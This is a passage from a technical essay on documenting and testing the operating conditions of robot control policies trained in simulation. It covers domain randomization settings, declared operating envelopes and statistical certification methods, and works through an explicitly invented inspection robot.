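The engineers tested the robot outdoors on a trail about a kilometre long in Zurich, making 79 autonomous runs on four days in April and May. Six of the runs together covered the trail, and the longest of the six was 220 metres. Only two of the 79 ended with the robot balancing at a standstill. The median distance was about 74 metres, excluding the second day, when the engineers stopped after ten runs.

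In simulation, 91% of robots survived the hardest level of the synthetic trails, each 36 metres long. If falls were equally likely on every metre, half of the robots would have fallen after about seven trails, or 260 metres. This distance can only be compared roughly with the outdoor runs, because the real trail was not one of the simulated ones and *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* makes no direct comparison.

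The engineers classified the 67 falls from the other three days by their main cause:

| Main cause | Falls |
|---|---|
| Robot left the trail | 23 |
| Wheels slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Robot hit a narrow obstacle | 14 |
| Robot's map misrepresented the path ahead | 10 |

Many of these falls had little to do with the ranges in the first table. Roots and thin trunks were too small to appear in the height measurements the policy received. Tall grass appeared as solid ground at its full height, so the robot's map showed a narrowed or blocked path. By the day the engineers cut short, the trees had come into leaf, and the camera software marked 12% of the driven path as impassable, compared with 3% before. The median distance on the lower part of the trail fell from 77 to 25 metres. An ODD for this robot would need an entry for foliage, which nobody could have derived from ranges for friction,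 mass and pushes.

Friction is the only cause in the list that a randomization range describes, and the engineers had chosen conservative values for it. They widened the ranges slightly for the last day, but the distance before a fall did not differ significantly from that on the first and third days. They did not report the friction of the gravel, so it is unclear whether it was within the trained range or below it when the wheels slipped.

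## What is lost in training code and what a written envelope would record

Suppose the inspection robot falls in the wet hall, and an investigator wants to know whether the supplier meant it to walk there. A technician measures the floor's friction at 0.45, which is between the two values the training file lists for floor friction, 0.4 and 1.0. The file doesn't show whether the simulator set friction to these values or multiplied another value by them, whether it ever drew a value near 0.4, why an engineer chose 0.4, or whether anyone at the company considered wet floors. The investigator can recover some of this from other files. The rest exists only in the engineers' memories, and the supplier loses it when they leave. A declared envelope can record these facts if it has a field for each.

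### Meaning and unit

A range in a training file is a pair of numbers, and their meaning depends on a setting next to them. *Domain Randomization*, part of the documentation of mjlab, a toolkit for training robots in the MuJoCo simulator, describes three operations. For a robot torso that weighs 10 kg in the model, the pair (0.8, 1.2) gives:

| Operation | Effect of the draw | Simulated mass |
|---|---|---|
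| "abs" | Replaces the model's value | 0.8 to 1.2 kg |
| "scale" | Multiplies the model's value | 8 to 12 kg |
| "add" | Adds to the model's value | 10.8 to 11.2 kg |

mjlab replaces the value if the engineer doesn't specify an operation. Isaac Lab has the same three operations. Its mass function requires the engineer to choose one, while its motor-gain function replaces the value by default. To interpret a multiplier, the reader also needs the model's own value, which is usually in another file. The Genesis World example that multiplies friction by 0.5 to 1.5 produces coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2 if the model's coefficient is 0.8, but from 0.25 to 0.75 if it is 0.5.

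The meaning of the two numbers also depends on the chosen distribution. For a uniform distribution they are end points, but for a Gaussian mjlab takes them as the mean and standard deviation. With a Gaussian, the pair (0.4, 1.0) would make about a third of the draws negative, which is impossible for friction.

Units are easy to get wrong because the file seldom includes them. mjlab reads rotations in radians and does not check the unit, so an engineer who types 1 and means one degree rotates the part by up to 57°. Kaakai and colleagues call data an "inlier" when an error of this sort moves it into the permitted domain. In their example, a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, which is hard to detect because 2,000 feet is an ordinary height for a take-off.

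Comments in the code do not always help. One of mjlab's examples varies a robot's mass through a parameter $\alpha$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the comment beside it gives the effect as ±10%. According to the same page, however, mass scales with $e^{2\alpha}$, and

$$e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82, \qquad e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$$

so the simulated mass varies from 18% below nominal to 22% above. A supplier who copied the comment into a manual would be out by a factor of two.

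Randomizing "mass" changes different physical properties in different simulators. Genesis World's function changes a body part's mass but not its inertia, the resistance to being turned. mjlab's simplest function does the same and issues a warning, because this is correct only for a point mass added exactly at the part's centre of mass. Isaac Lab by default scales the inertia in proportion to the mass, as if the whole part had become denser. Neither method models a gas detector bolted to a robot's back, which also raises the centre of mass. For the inspection robot, "payload, 0 to 5 kg" is therefore incomplete until the supplier adds where on the body the simulator attached the payload.

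### The values the simulator drew

Friction in a simulator belongs to a surface, and a foot touching a floor involves two surfaces. The simulator has to combine their coefficients, and different rules give different results. If the engineers draw the foot's coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0 and leave the floor's at 0.8, the robot experiences:

| Rule for combining | Friction in the contact |
|---|---|
| Foot's value takes priority | 0.4 to 1.0 |
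| Average | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Product | 0.32 to 0.8 |
| Smaller value | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Larger value | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Isaac Lab's users can choose any of the last four, and the source code of its predecessor, Isaac Orbit, averaged the coefficients by default. MuJoCo uses the coefficient of the surface with the higher priority, or the larger coefficient if the priorities are equal. The advice in mjlab is therefore to give the robot's feet priority over the terrain. If an engineer forgot to do this, the training file would include a coefficient of 0.4 even though the robot had never walked on anything below 0.8. Using the same coefficients in another simulator can also change the resulting friction. In Isaac Lab's current source code, all the physics engines share the friction coefficients, but the combining rules work only with PhysX, Nvidia's engine.

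Another hidden choice is whether the feet share a value. Isaac Lab assigns friction at random to each piece of the robot's geometry, so in one simulated world the left front foot may slip while the others grip. This is good practice for a robot that treads on a loose sheet of paper, but a wet floor makes all four feet slip. If each foot gets its own draw from 0.4 to 1.0, all four are below 0.46 in only

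$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

or one world in 10,000. With 4,096 simulated robots, there would usually be no such robot at all. mjlab has a setting for the friction of foot-floor pairs that makes all the selected pairs in a world share one value. The setting is a single word in the configuration, and whether the training included wet floors depends on it.

The number of distinct values can also be small. PhysX crashes if a scene has more than 64,000 materials, so Isaac Lab draws a fixed number of materials, called buckets, once at the start and assigns them to the robots. With ten buckets, the chance that none lies in the lowest tenth of the friction range is 35% ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), in which case no foot touches a surface that slippery during training. With 64 buckets, the chance is about 0.1%. Isaac Lab corrects draws in which sliding friction exceeds static friction only if the engineer sets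 a flag. Without the flag, half of the draws are physically impossible when both coefficients come from the same range.

The effect of a range also depends on when the program draws from it. The mjlab page on randomization draws foot friction between 0.3 and 1.2 afresh for every episode. An example on another mjlab page uses the same range but draws once at start-up, so each simulated robot keeps the same foot friction for the whole run. Nvidia's *Domain Randomization for RL* describes older tools in which start-up draws work only for mass, density and scale, and the program can add noise at intervals on top of a value it drew at the last reset. If the reset line set noise of ±0.1 and the interval line ±0.05, the combined noise could reach ±0.15, a figure that neither line contains.

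Some ranges are not ranges of values at all. mjlab shows how to make friction wander by adding a small random step, between −0.01 and 0.01, to the current value every half second to a second. Such steps have a standard deviation of about 0.0058. An hour of simulated time contains about 4,800 of them, so unless something resets the friction, its standard deviation after an hour is

$$0.0058 \times \sqrt{4800} \approx 0.40$$

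The file may list a friction change of 0.01 when the friction has moved by forty times as much, because changes can accumulate from one reset to the next. mjlab's built-in operations prevent this by always starting from the model's original value, as Isaac Lab does for mass and joint friction. But Nvidia's *Isaac Sim Replicator Domain Randomization* describes a scaling operation that multiplies the current value. If a program did that literally at each reset, with factors from 0.9 to 1.1, ten resets could multiply the original value by 2.6. With automatic procedures, such as OpenAI's for the robot hand, the file does not contain the final ranges.

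Finally, a range written in the code may have had no effect. According to its documentation, Genesis World can give each simulated robot its own motor gains or link masses only if the engineer turned on an option when building the scene. In mjlab, all the simulated worlds share one copy of each parameter until the program allocates separate copies. The built-in functions do this, but a custom function that skips the step changes that parameter in every world at once. The older Nvidia tool drew new values at a reset only if the engineer's code passed it the indices of the robots being reset.

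A careful engineer can work all this out from the code, given the right versions of everything. It is easier to have the training program read the values back from the simulator after all the settings have taken effect, and save their distribution with the policy. The record needs to include the smallest and largest friction that occurred in a contact, how often values near each end occurred, and which quantities varied together. Engineers can easily collect this during training, but an investigator two years later would have to rebuild the software to get it.

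### Kind and source

A saved distribution still does not explain why its range was chosen. *Domain Randomization* in UniLab's documentation lists the randomization in a collection of robot training tasks. Everything on the page comes from the code, and "nothing is inferred from design intent". That is an honest policy for documentation written after the fact, but a reader who needs the intent must find it elsewhere.

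Menlo's documentation for its Asimov walking robot shows what engineers can add with little effort. Menlo's *Domain Randomization* prints a reason beside every range. These are some of them:

| Quantity | Range | Menlo's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-angle offset | ±0.02 rad | Calibration error |
| Motor gains | 90 to 110% | Variation in motor response |
| Toe stiffness | 3.5 to 5.5 Nm/rad | Variation between springs |
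| Foot friction | 1.0 to 1.5 | Variation between surfaces |
| Observation delay | 0 to 2 steps | Timing jitter on the data bus |
| Pushes | About ±0.5 m/s | External disturbances |

The delay ranges correspond to variation that Menlo's engineers measured in the robot's wiring and firmware, and Menlo warns on the page against treating them as generic noise. An engineer who replaced the wiring would know from this that the old range no longer applied, but might leave it unchanged if the only record were "0 to 2" in a configuration file.

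The reasons also make it easier to sort the entries by kind. Joint offsets and toe springs are conditions of the machine, which a technician can measure, while surface variation is a condition of the world. Pushes are still hard to classify, because "disturbances" could mean that Menlo's engineers expected people to bump into the robot or only that they wanted it to practise recovering its balance. The friction range also needs more explanation, because "surface variation" is the right reason but doesn't make the range usable for choosing a floor. The range starts at 1.0, the top of the values that LeggedGym-Ex gives for rubber on concrete, so either the robot's feet are unusually grippy or the number is a simulator setting that differs from the friction of a real floor.

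The source field should distinguish a measured limit from one that an engineer guessed or tuned until the policy worked. Without it, readers cannot judge a change to the limit. Raising the minimum friction from 0.4 to 0.45 in the next version would exclude customers if the 0.4 came from measurements of their wet floors, but would not matter if it came from an earlier paper.

### Fixed values, combinations and exclusions

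Menlo also lists what its engineers left fixed during initial training. They kept gravity constant because it does not vary meaningfully where the robot will work, and link lengths because the drawings already matched the hardware closely. They kept body mass constant because varying it widely made learning less stable when the robot was first learning to walk. None of the three appears in a configuration file, so the file does not show that they were fixed for different reasons. A customer can ignore the first two, but anyone who wants to load the robot should worry about body mass.

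The record therefore needs a line for each quantity that was fixed in training but could differ at a customer's site, with its training value. For the inspection robot, these include the slope of the floor and the absence of stairs, hoses and wet patches. An external list of conditions, such as ISO's, helps the supplier find these quantities.

Combinations get their own field because separate lines cannot express them. Exclusions also get their own field, and each needs a reason. A supplier may exclude ramps because the robot fell on them, because nobody has tried them, or because the company sells another model for ramps. A site manager would want to know the reason before asking for an exception, and an engineer would want to know it when deciding whether a new policy can drop the exclusion.

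### Version and owner

Each record describes one policy. To identify it, the supplier needs the versions of the policy, the training file, the robot model, the simulator and the toolkit. The last three supply the base values and defaults. An older version of mjlab's documentation called for a flag, `domain_randomization=True`, that the current examples don't contain. An old training file run with new software, or the reverse, may not produce the distribution its author saw. The robot's firmware version belongs in the same field, because a new motor driver can change the delay between command and movement even if the policy is unchanged.

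The owner is the person or office that can change the declaration and is responsible for it. Without an owner, the site manager has nobody to ask and the representative has no authority to reply. Engineers who edit a range to make training converge don't think they are changing a promise to customers, and they are right if there is no declaration.

### The inspection robot's record

The supplier's record might look like this. All the figures are invented, like the robot.

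| Quantity | Kind | Drawn in training | Declared for use | Basis of the declared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | World | 0.4 to 1.0, uniform, same for all feet, new each episode | 0.50 or more, measured with a new foot | Lowest simulated value plus a margin of 0.10 |
| Payload | Machine | 0 to 5 kg on the centre of the back | 0 to 5 kg on the centre mount | Design requirement |
| Payload with friction | Combination | Drawn independently | Above 4.5 kg only on floors of 0.56 or more | Falls in tests |
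| Motor strength | Machine | 90 to 110% | At least 92% at the yearly service | Bench measurement |
| Action delay | Machine | 0 to 20 ms | Firmware 4.1 only | Measured delay of 6 to 14 ms |
| Sideways pushes | Stand-in | Up to 0.5 m/s | No entry | Training aid |
| Floor slope | World | Fixed at zero | Up to 2% | Tests on a sloping floor |
| Change from dry to wet floor | World | Never | Excluded | Not yet tested |
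| Stairs, ramps, hoses, rubber mats | World | Never | Excluded | Not yet tested |

A header above the table would list the policy's version (say, 2.3), the versions of the files and software used to produce it, the owner, and the date of the last review.

The simulator went down to a friction of 0.40, but the record asks for floors measured at 0.50 or more. The difference has three parts. Repeated readings on one floor differ by up to 0.04, so a floor that measures 0.50 may really have 0.46. A foot near the end of its service life grips less than the new foot that the technician measures with, and the supplier allows another 0.04 for this. Industrial floors often fall slightly towards a drain, and a 2% slope uses up about 0.02 of the available grip. In the worst case the robot is left with

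$$0.50 - 0.04 - 0.04 - 0.02 = 0.40$$

which is the grip of the most slippery floor in its training. The supplier simply added the three parts. A statistician might argue for a smaller total, since all three are rarely at their worst together, but a worn foot on a sloping floor is common enough. The limit for heavy payloads has the same margin. In tests the robot fell with more than 4.5 kg when friction was below 0.46, and $0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56$.

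The margin does not cover errors in the simulator's friction rule. A real rubber foot on a film of water may behave unlike any simulated foot with the same coefficient, and only tests on real floors can show whether it does. The declaration sets no upper limit for friction, although training stopped at 1.0. The supplier instead excludes rubber mats, reasoning that other floors at these sites seldom grip more strongly than dry concrete.

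The manager can now look up the gas detector. It weighs 4 kg, which is allowed on any floor with friction of 0.50 or more. If the wet hall measures 0.52, both the weight and the friction are within the limits. But the robot would have to step from a dry corridor onto the wet floor, which the record excludes because each simulated floor had the same friction everywhere. The manager therefore can't use the robot there, at least until the supplier has tested that step. Nobody could have learned this from the original table of ranges. The investigator can also see that a floor of 0.45 is outside the declared envelope, and would next ask whether anyone had given the site the record and the means to measure its floor.

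### Existing templates

Suppliers can take part of the format from aviation. Kaakai and colleagues sort the ODD parameters of aircraft components that contain machine learning into three groups, which also suit robots well. Environmental parameters, such as temperature, dust or brightness, are outside the product. Operational parameters, such as speed and angle of attack, are inside it. Health parameters specify whether the system must also work with worn or failed parts. For the inspection robot, the floor would be environmental, walking speed operational, and the condition of the motors a health parameter. Each parameter has admissible values and, where relevant, a distribution, which a table of ranges lacks, of how often those values occur over time.

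The aviation scheme also distinguishes an as-specified domain from an as-operated one. Its take-off component has a specified limit of Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that somebody will discover in service, in which case the as-operated domain extends to perhaps Mach 0.5. The robot's supplier would be in the same position if it learned that half its customers bolt a spare battery beside the detector. It could add that discovery to a record with a date and an owner. The aviation scheme has no group for stand-ins such as pushes and random forces. A supplier who starts from a randomization configuration needs one so that nobody mistakes the stand-ins for permissions.

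OpenODD is the obvious candidate for the file format. ASAM released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. An author can write the ODD in YAML (a plain-text format common in configuration files), in a spreadsheet or in a language for driving scenarios, and software can translate between them. The engineer could keep the record next to the training file while the manager reads it as a table. Carmakers are beginning to use OpenODD. At ASAM's technical seminar in 2026, a Volkswagen engineer described its implementation for the company's self-driving ID Buzz vans, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

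An earlier ASAM concept paper sets out the requirements behind the format, several of which address problems described above. Units are compulsory except for pure ratios. Every situation must be either inside the ODD or outside it. An author can make one condition depend on another, and can define a plain label through measurements, so that "heavy rain" means more than 5 mm per hour in drops larger than 1 mm. "Wet sealed concrete" could be defined the same way.

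None of the paper's fifteen groups of requirements covers where a limit came from or which values a simulator sampled. That is reasonable for a format meant to describe operating conditions. The inspection robot's supplier could put the "declared for use" column into OpenODD and keep the training columns in an attached file.

### Conditions derived from recorded data

Engineers train some policies partly on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another controller operating the robot. Randomization ranges don't describe the conditions in those recordings. If an operator drove the inspection robot round three warehouses in June, the policy learned from those floors, but the only information about them is in the data.

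Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to derive an ODD from such recordings. Experts normally write an ODD early in a project. The ranges of single parameters are often evident to them, but the relations between parameters are much harder to foresee, especially when they depend on something like the weather. Christensen and colleagues therefore start with recorded operating points $x_i$, each a list of numbers such as friction and payload, and surround each with a function that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

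$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_i)^{\top} \Sigma_i^{-1} (x - x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how quickly it falls in each direction. They then combine the functions into one score,

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right)$$

and count a condition as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold $\zeta$. If a new condition lies one length scale from each of two recorded points, each function gives 0.61 and the combined score is $1 - 0.39^2 \approx 0.85$. At two length scales from each, the score is only 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would admit the first and reject the second.

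The method sets the threshold using recordings reserved for this purpose and a documented limit on how many good conditions it may wrongly exclude. Engineers can also supply points known to be outside the ODD. If one scores too high, the method shrinks the nearest functions until it no longer does.

The derived ODD has an advantage over a box when conditions are related. Suppose the robot carried up to 5 kg on dry floors but at most 2 kg on wet ones. The smallest box containing the data spans 0 to 5 kg and dry to wet floors, so it includes 5 kg on a wet floor, which nobody tried. The derived ODD would exclude that combination. The method also keeps the recording identifiers and the number of times each condition occurred, so a reviewer can trace any part of the boundary to the runs behind it, which is the purpose of a "source" field.

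The method can use only recorded data, and few robots log floor friction. The region it derives shows where the data came from, which may include floors where the robot stumbled unless an engineer marks those points as outside. A site manager also could not use a boundary made of thousands of small functions. A supplier could instead use the region to check a declaration that a person wrote, and ask for a reason wherever the declaration goes beyond the data.

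### Starting from the declaration

So far the supplier has started from a finished configuration and derived a statement that customers can use. Kaakai and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which designers first allocate a domain to the learned component and then collect training data that represent it. Designers can then also see from the declaration which data are missing. In their example, there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the learned model to altitudes at or above sea level, although the component around it must still handle airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level. Everyone involved therefore knows before the first flight that some other function has to take over at those airports.

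For the inspection robot, the supplier would begin by visiting halls like the manager's. The visits might produce a draft declaration with wet floors down to 0.50, slopes up to 2%, wet patches on dry concrete, and a 4 kg detector on the centre mount. Each line then calls for something in the simulator:

- Friction starts at 0.40 or below, to leave room for the margin, and all four feet share it.
- Some simulated floors consist of tiles with different friction, so that the robot practises stepping from dry to wet.
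- The floor tilts by up to 3%, a little more than the declared slope.
- The payload has the size and position of a real detector, and heavy payloads on slippery floors occur more often than independent draws would produce them.

The engineers may still add pushes and random forces, and make any range wider than declared if this helps. Each entry in the configuration would either point to a line of the declaration or carry the label "training aid". If an engineer later narrows the friction range because training fails to converge, its entry points to the declaration's promise about wet floors, and the owner has to decide whether to keep that promise.

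This order takes longer. It suits a company that has customers, but a research group that does not yet know whether its robot can walk has little reason to follow it. It also depends on the quality of the first draft, so engineers need a way to revise that draft later. Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to examine data collected in service that fell outside the domain, because some of it may belong inside and reveal a missing requirement.

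### Objections to keeping a record

Code records what the simulator drew more exactly than prose does, and mjlab's mistaken ±10% is an example of an error in prose. A program should therefore fill in the "drawn in training" column from values it reads back during the run. But the code cannot supply the other columns. A reader cannot learn from the number 0.4 whether anyone has decided to sell the robot for wet floors. In many projects nobody has made that decision, and writing the record requires somebody to make it.

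A written record can also go out of date. If an engineer retrains the policy without updating the record, it still describes the old policy and is worse than no record. The supplier can guard against this simplest case by storing a checksum of the policy in the record and having the release software block any policy whose checksum does not match. A machine-readable format also helps. One use described in ASAM's concept paper is to compare two versions of an ODD and list the scenarios added or removed, which would show the supplier what to retest. Neither measure detects changes in the world. The detector's manufacturer may bring out a heavier model, or the site may change its floor cleaner, and the record will be out of date even though no one has edited a file. Catching such changes requires a review date and an owner who talks to customers, both of which cost money.

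The objection about false assurance is harder to answer. A table that lists "0.50 or more" looks authoritative, and a busy manager will read that column and skip the one that explains where the number came from. If the supplier has never tested the robot on a wet floor, the record may lead to a fall that a vaguer document would have prevented by making the manager more cautious. The supplier can reduce this risk by printing "not tested" in the same column as the permission, and by leaving out any condition until there is evidence for it. Most first records would then be short, which sales departments will dislike.

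Still, managers deploy robots even when they have no record of the policy's limits. They watch a demonstration, ask a colleague at another site and set their own limit, which is usually generous and which no engineer ever sees. A written limit may also be wrong, but other people can check it and have it corrected. If a robot falls on a floor with a measured friction coefficient of 0.52, and the written limit allows that floor, someone can take the result to the limit's named owner, who then has to change the number.

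## Testing and reviewing a declared envelope

A condition in the inspection robot's record belongs to its tested envelope only if there is evidence that the robot meets its requirement under that condition. The supplier can get some of this evidence with little effort by running the finished policy in the simulator again. How much the supplier can conclude from these runs depends on how many there are and how it chooses them.

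### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the supplier draws 300 worlds at random from the training ranges, runs the policy once in each, and sees no falls. If the policy's average failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which shrinks as $p$ rises. It reaches 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The supplier can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 1%. A policy with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

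Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general formula. If $k$ of $n$ trials fail, the upper limit $\bar\varepsilon$ on the failure rate, at confidence $1-\delta$, is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \bar\varepsilon^{\,j} (1-\bar\varepsilon)^{n-j} = \delta$$

One fall in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the robot falls at most once in a thousand rounds, the supplier would need 2,995 trials without a fall. The formula assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution and that the engineers did not use them to design the policy.

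A robot can have a low average failure rate even if it always falls when carrying heavy payloads on slippery floors, a corner of the envelope that holds 1% of the draws. A test of 300 random draws misses this corner entirely with probability $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or about one time in twenty. A test of 2,995 draws would almost certainly find it, but would still have about a 5% chance of missing a corner that holds 0.1% of the draws.

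### Testing by region

The supplier can decide in advance where to test rather than rely on luck. Dividing the ranges for friction and payload into ten parts each gives 100 cells. Three hundred random trials would put three in each cell on average but leave about five cells untested. If the supplier instead runs 59 trials in every cell and sees no falls, it can conclude that the failure rate in any one cell is below 5%, again with 95% confidence.

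With 100 such claims, a few may well be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the supplier can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells. Each cell then needs 149 trials without a fall, or 14,900 in total. A simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once can complete them in four batches.

The robot falls in all 149 trials in the cell with friction from 0.40 to 0.46 and payloads from 4.5 to 5 kg. The supplier removes this cell from the envelope and adds the record's margin of 0.10, so payloads above 4.5 kg require floor friction of at least 0.56. Under UL 4600, the supplier would also have to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. That argument would have to cover, for example, a site that bolts on a spare battery without measuring its floor again.

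The results for the other 99 cells remain valid, because the supplier allowed for 100 claims from the start. If one of the 300 random trials had ended in a fall, however, the supplier could not have cut out the conditions around it and reported 299 successes. It would have needed fresh draws from the trimmed envelope.

Testing every cell becomes impractical when many parameters matter. Five parameters, each divided into ten parts, make 100,000 cells, which by the same calculation need about 28 million trials. Searching for the limit takes fewer trials. If the robot walks with 4 kg and falls with 5 kg at a friction of 0.43, the engineers try 4.5 kg, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit. Five such steps locate the limit to within about 30 grams. This works only if a heavier payload is always harder to carry and the outcome does not vary from run to run.

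### Searching for the boundary and certifying the policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, describe a more general search and use it to decide whether a trained policy may control an industrial process. They tested it on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. On the paper machine they varied sensor noise, delay and drift, which resemble the conditions in a randomization configuration.

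The procedure starts with a deployment contract that specifies a distribution of operating conditions, the largest acceptable failure probability (5%), a limit on wrong approvals (10%), and a conventional fallback controller. Jang and colleagues draw 70% of the contract's conditions from nominal operation and 30% from stress scenarios. A policy that never fails in nominal conditions could therefore fail in one in every six stress scenarios and still meet the 5% limit.

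They score each run from 0 to 1, with deductions for violating limits, for severe outcomes and for slow recovery, and count a score below $h = 0.8$ as a failure. After 50 initial runs, a Gaussian process predicts the score everywhere else. This is a statistical model that gives each untested condition $x$ a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next run uses the condition with the highest value of

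$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - h| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\, w(x)$$

The first term favours conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, and the second favours those where the model's predictions are uncertain. The weight $w(x)$ is high for conditions that are common under the contract. This reduces the number of runs needed to test whether the average failure rate under the contract exceeds 5%. It is less suitable for finding rare conditions that cause failure, so a supplier who wanted to narrow an envelope might reduce the weighting.

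The certificate comes from a comparison with other policies. Jang and colleagues trained about 500 of these and ran the same search on each. A neural network, which they had trained on 200 further policies, converts a summary of each search into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. They then run each of the 500 policies on fresh draws from the contract and label it unsafe if more than 5% of these runs fail. A safe policy gets an error score of 0, and an unsafe one gets $1 - \hat p$, which is large if the network wrongly considered it safe. With 500 policies and a 10% limit, the correction $q$ is the 451st smallest error score. For a new policy, the rule is:

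- If $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, deploy it.
- If $\hat p > 0.05$, do not deploy it.
- Otherwise abstain, and let the conventional controller run the process.

A new policy that is unsafe but passes the rule has a predicted risk of at most $0.05 - q$, so its error score is at least $0.95 + q$, which is more than $q$. If the new policy is of the same kind as the other 500, the probability that its score exceeds $q$ is at most 10%, so the probability that it is both deployed and unsafe is also at most 10%.

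The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the rule deploys half of all policies, up to a fifth of those deployed can be unsafe. If no more than 10% of all policies are unsafe, deploying every one untested would also satisfy the guarantee.

The measured results were better than the guarantee. On average over the two processes, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, and the procedure reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. The best of the other methods used an ensemble of networks; 8.6% of its deployed policies were unsafe, and it reached a decision for 79.8%. The search took 152 runs, compared with 320 for the ensemble. Without the option to abstain, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

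The guarantee requires the new policy and the 500 to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that nobody could tell from how they were made which one was new. It also requires that the engineers not reuse runs from the search to label policies, and not adjust the network afterwards. Jang and colleagues made their 500 policies by combining 18 training settings with 28 random seeds, and call this a practical approximation. The inspection robot's supplier would find exchangeability harder to achieve, because it has one policy, picked for walking better than the others. Jang and colleagues say this kind of selection violates exchangeability.

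The contract also has to match actual use. The share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the share at 30% to 9.2%.

### Guarantees and their distributions

Two other methods build the guarantee into the design of the controller. Paccagnan and colleagues describe one of them, Pick-to-Learn, which starts with a fixed set of sampled cases. The engineers run the current design on all of them, add the case with the worst violation to the design data, and redesign. They stop when the design succeeds on every case they have not added. A design that needed few added cases gets a tight bound, because it succeeded on all the others, which were not used to design it.

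Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, applied this to a simulated spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. Using 600 simulated landings, they certified with 99.9% confidence that the probability of violating a limit was at most 4.9%. In 1,000 new landings, 3.1% violated a limit. Their initial controller, designed on a simplified model for a 5% risk, violated a limit in 9.6% of landings.

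The testers added landings in batches of 100 and stopped at the first batch that met their 5% target. A conservative correction for the six attempts lowers the confidence to 99.4%.

The controller in this example was a set of planned commands and feedback gains that a computer can recalculate after each pick, whereas the inspection robot would need further training after each one. Pick-to-Learn is most attractive when data are scarce, because it needs no separate test set. A supplier with a fast simulator can draw more test worlds instead.

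Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, certify a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. They choose a first distribution before looking at any data, then use example environments to find a better one. The guarantee is tighter with more examples and when the new distribution stays close to the first. For a simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles, they used 100 examples to guarantee an 82.2% success rate with 99% confidence, and the actual rate was about 91.3%. The guarantee applies to a robot that draws its policy at random from the distribution, so it does not certify any single policy that a supplier might copy onto every robot.

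| Method | What the guarantee limits | Distribution it is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Failure rate of one finished policy | The simulated worlds drawn for the test |
| DEPLOY-RL | Chance of deploying an unsafe policy | The pool of policies and the contract's simulated conditions |
| Pick-to-Learn, as Kong and colleagues used it | Violation probability of one controller | The simulator's starting states, gravity values and random disturbances |
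| PAC-Bayes control | Average cost over random policies | The source of the example environments |

Majumdar and colleagues also extend their bound to environments drawn from a different distribution than the examples, as long as a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions stays below a chosen limit. In their test, the obstacles' average radius could be 11 cm larger. With 5,000 examples, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% for any permitted distribution, compared with 93.0% for the original one. The inspection robot's supplier could use such an allowance if it did not know how often a site's floor would be wet.

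### Errors that every trial shares

None of these guarantees covers an error in the simulator itself. If a simulated rubber foot grips a wet floor better than a real one does, it does so in all 14,900 trials. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), on a robot that catches objects, separates the two sources of error. If $\hat J_N$ is the average cost over $N$ simulated draws, $J_S$ the average over the whole simulated distribution and $J_T$ the average in the real world, then

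$$|J_T - \hat J_N| \le |J_S - \hat J_N| + |J_T - J_S|$$

More draws shrink the first term on the right but leave the second unchanged. In the analysis, the second term is a difference between the simulated and real distributions of physical parameters. The analysis therefore seems to depend on the assumption, which Chen and colleagues also make in their proofs, that some simulator setting would reproduce reality.

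The direction of the simulator's error also matters. According to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a gap between simulator and reality means a safety guarantee requires more data only when the simulator is optimistic. If the simulated robot falls more often than the real one, the supplier declares a narrower envelope than it could, which is safe. But nobody can know the direction of the error without observing the real robot.

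*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) presents one possible form for a bound on the sim-to-real gap. The bound limits the difference between two models of a system's motion for every state and command, with a stated probability. For one of those models to represent the real robot, engineers have to take its data from hardware.

Hardware trials can also replace simulated ones in the calculations above. Majumdar and colleagues point out that engineers need no model if they run the policy on the physical system in each example environment, which is practical at least for tasks such as grasping, where a failure is harmless. They tested their own method on a small drone. The guaranteed success rate, calculated from 1,000 simulated environments, was 88.6%, and the drone completed 18 of 20 real flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee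 but is only weak evidence for it, because by the same formula 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

### Planning the tests before training

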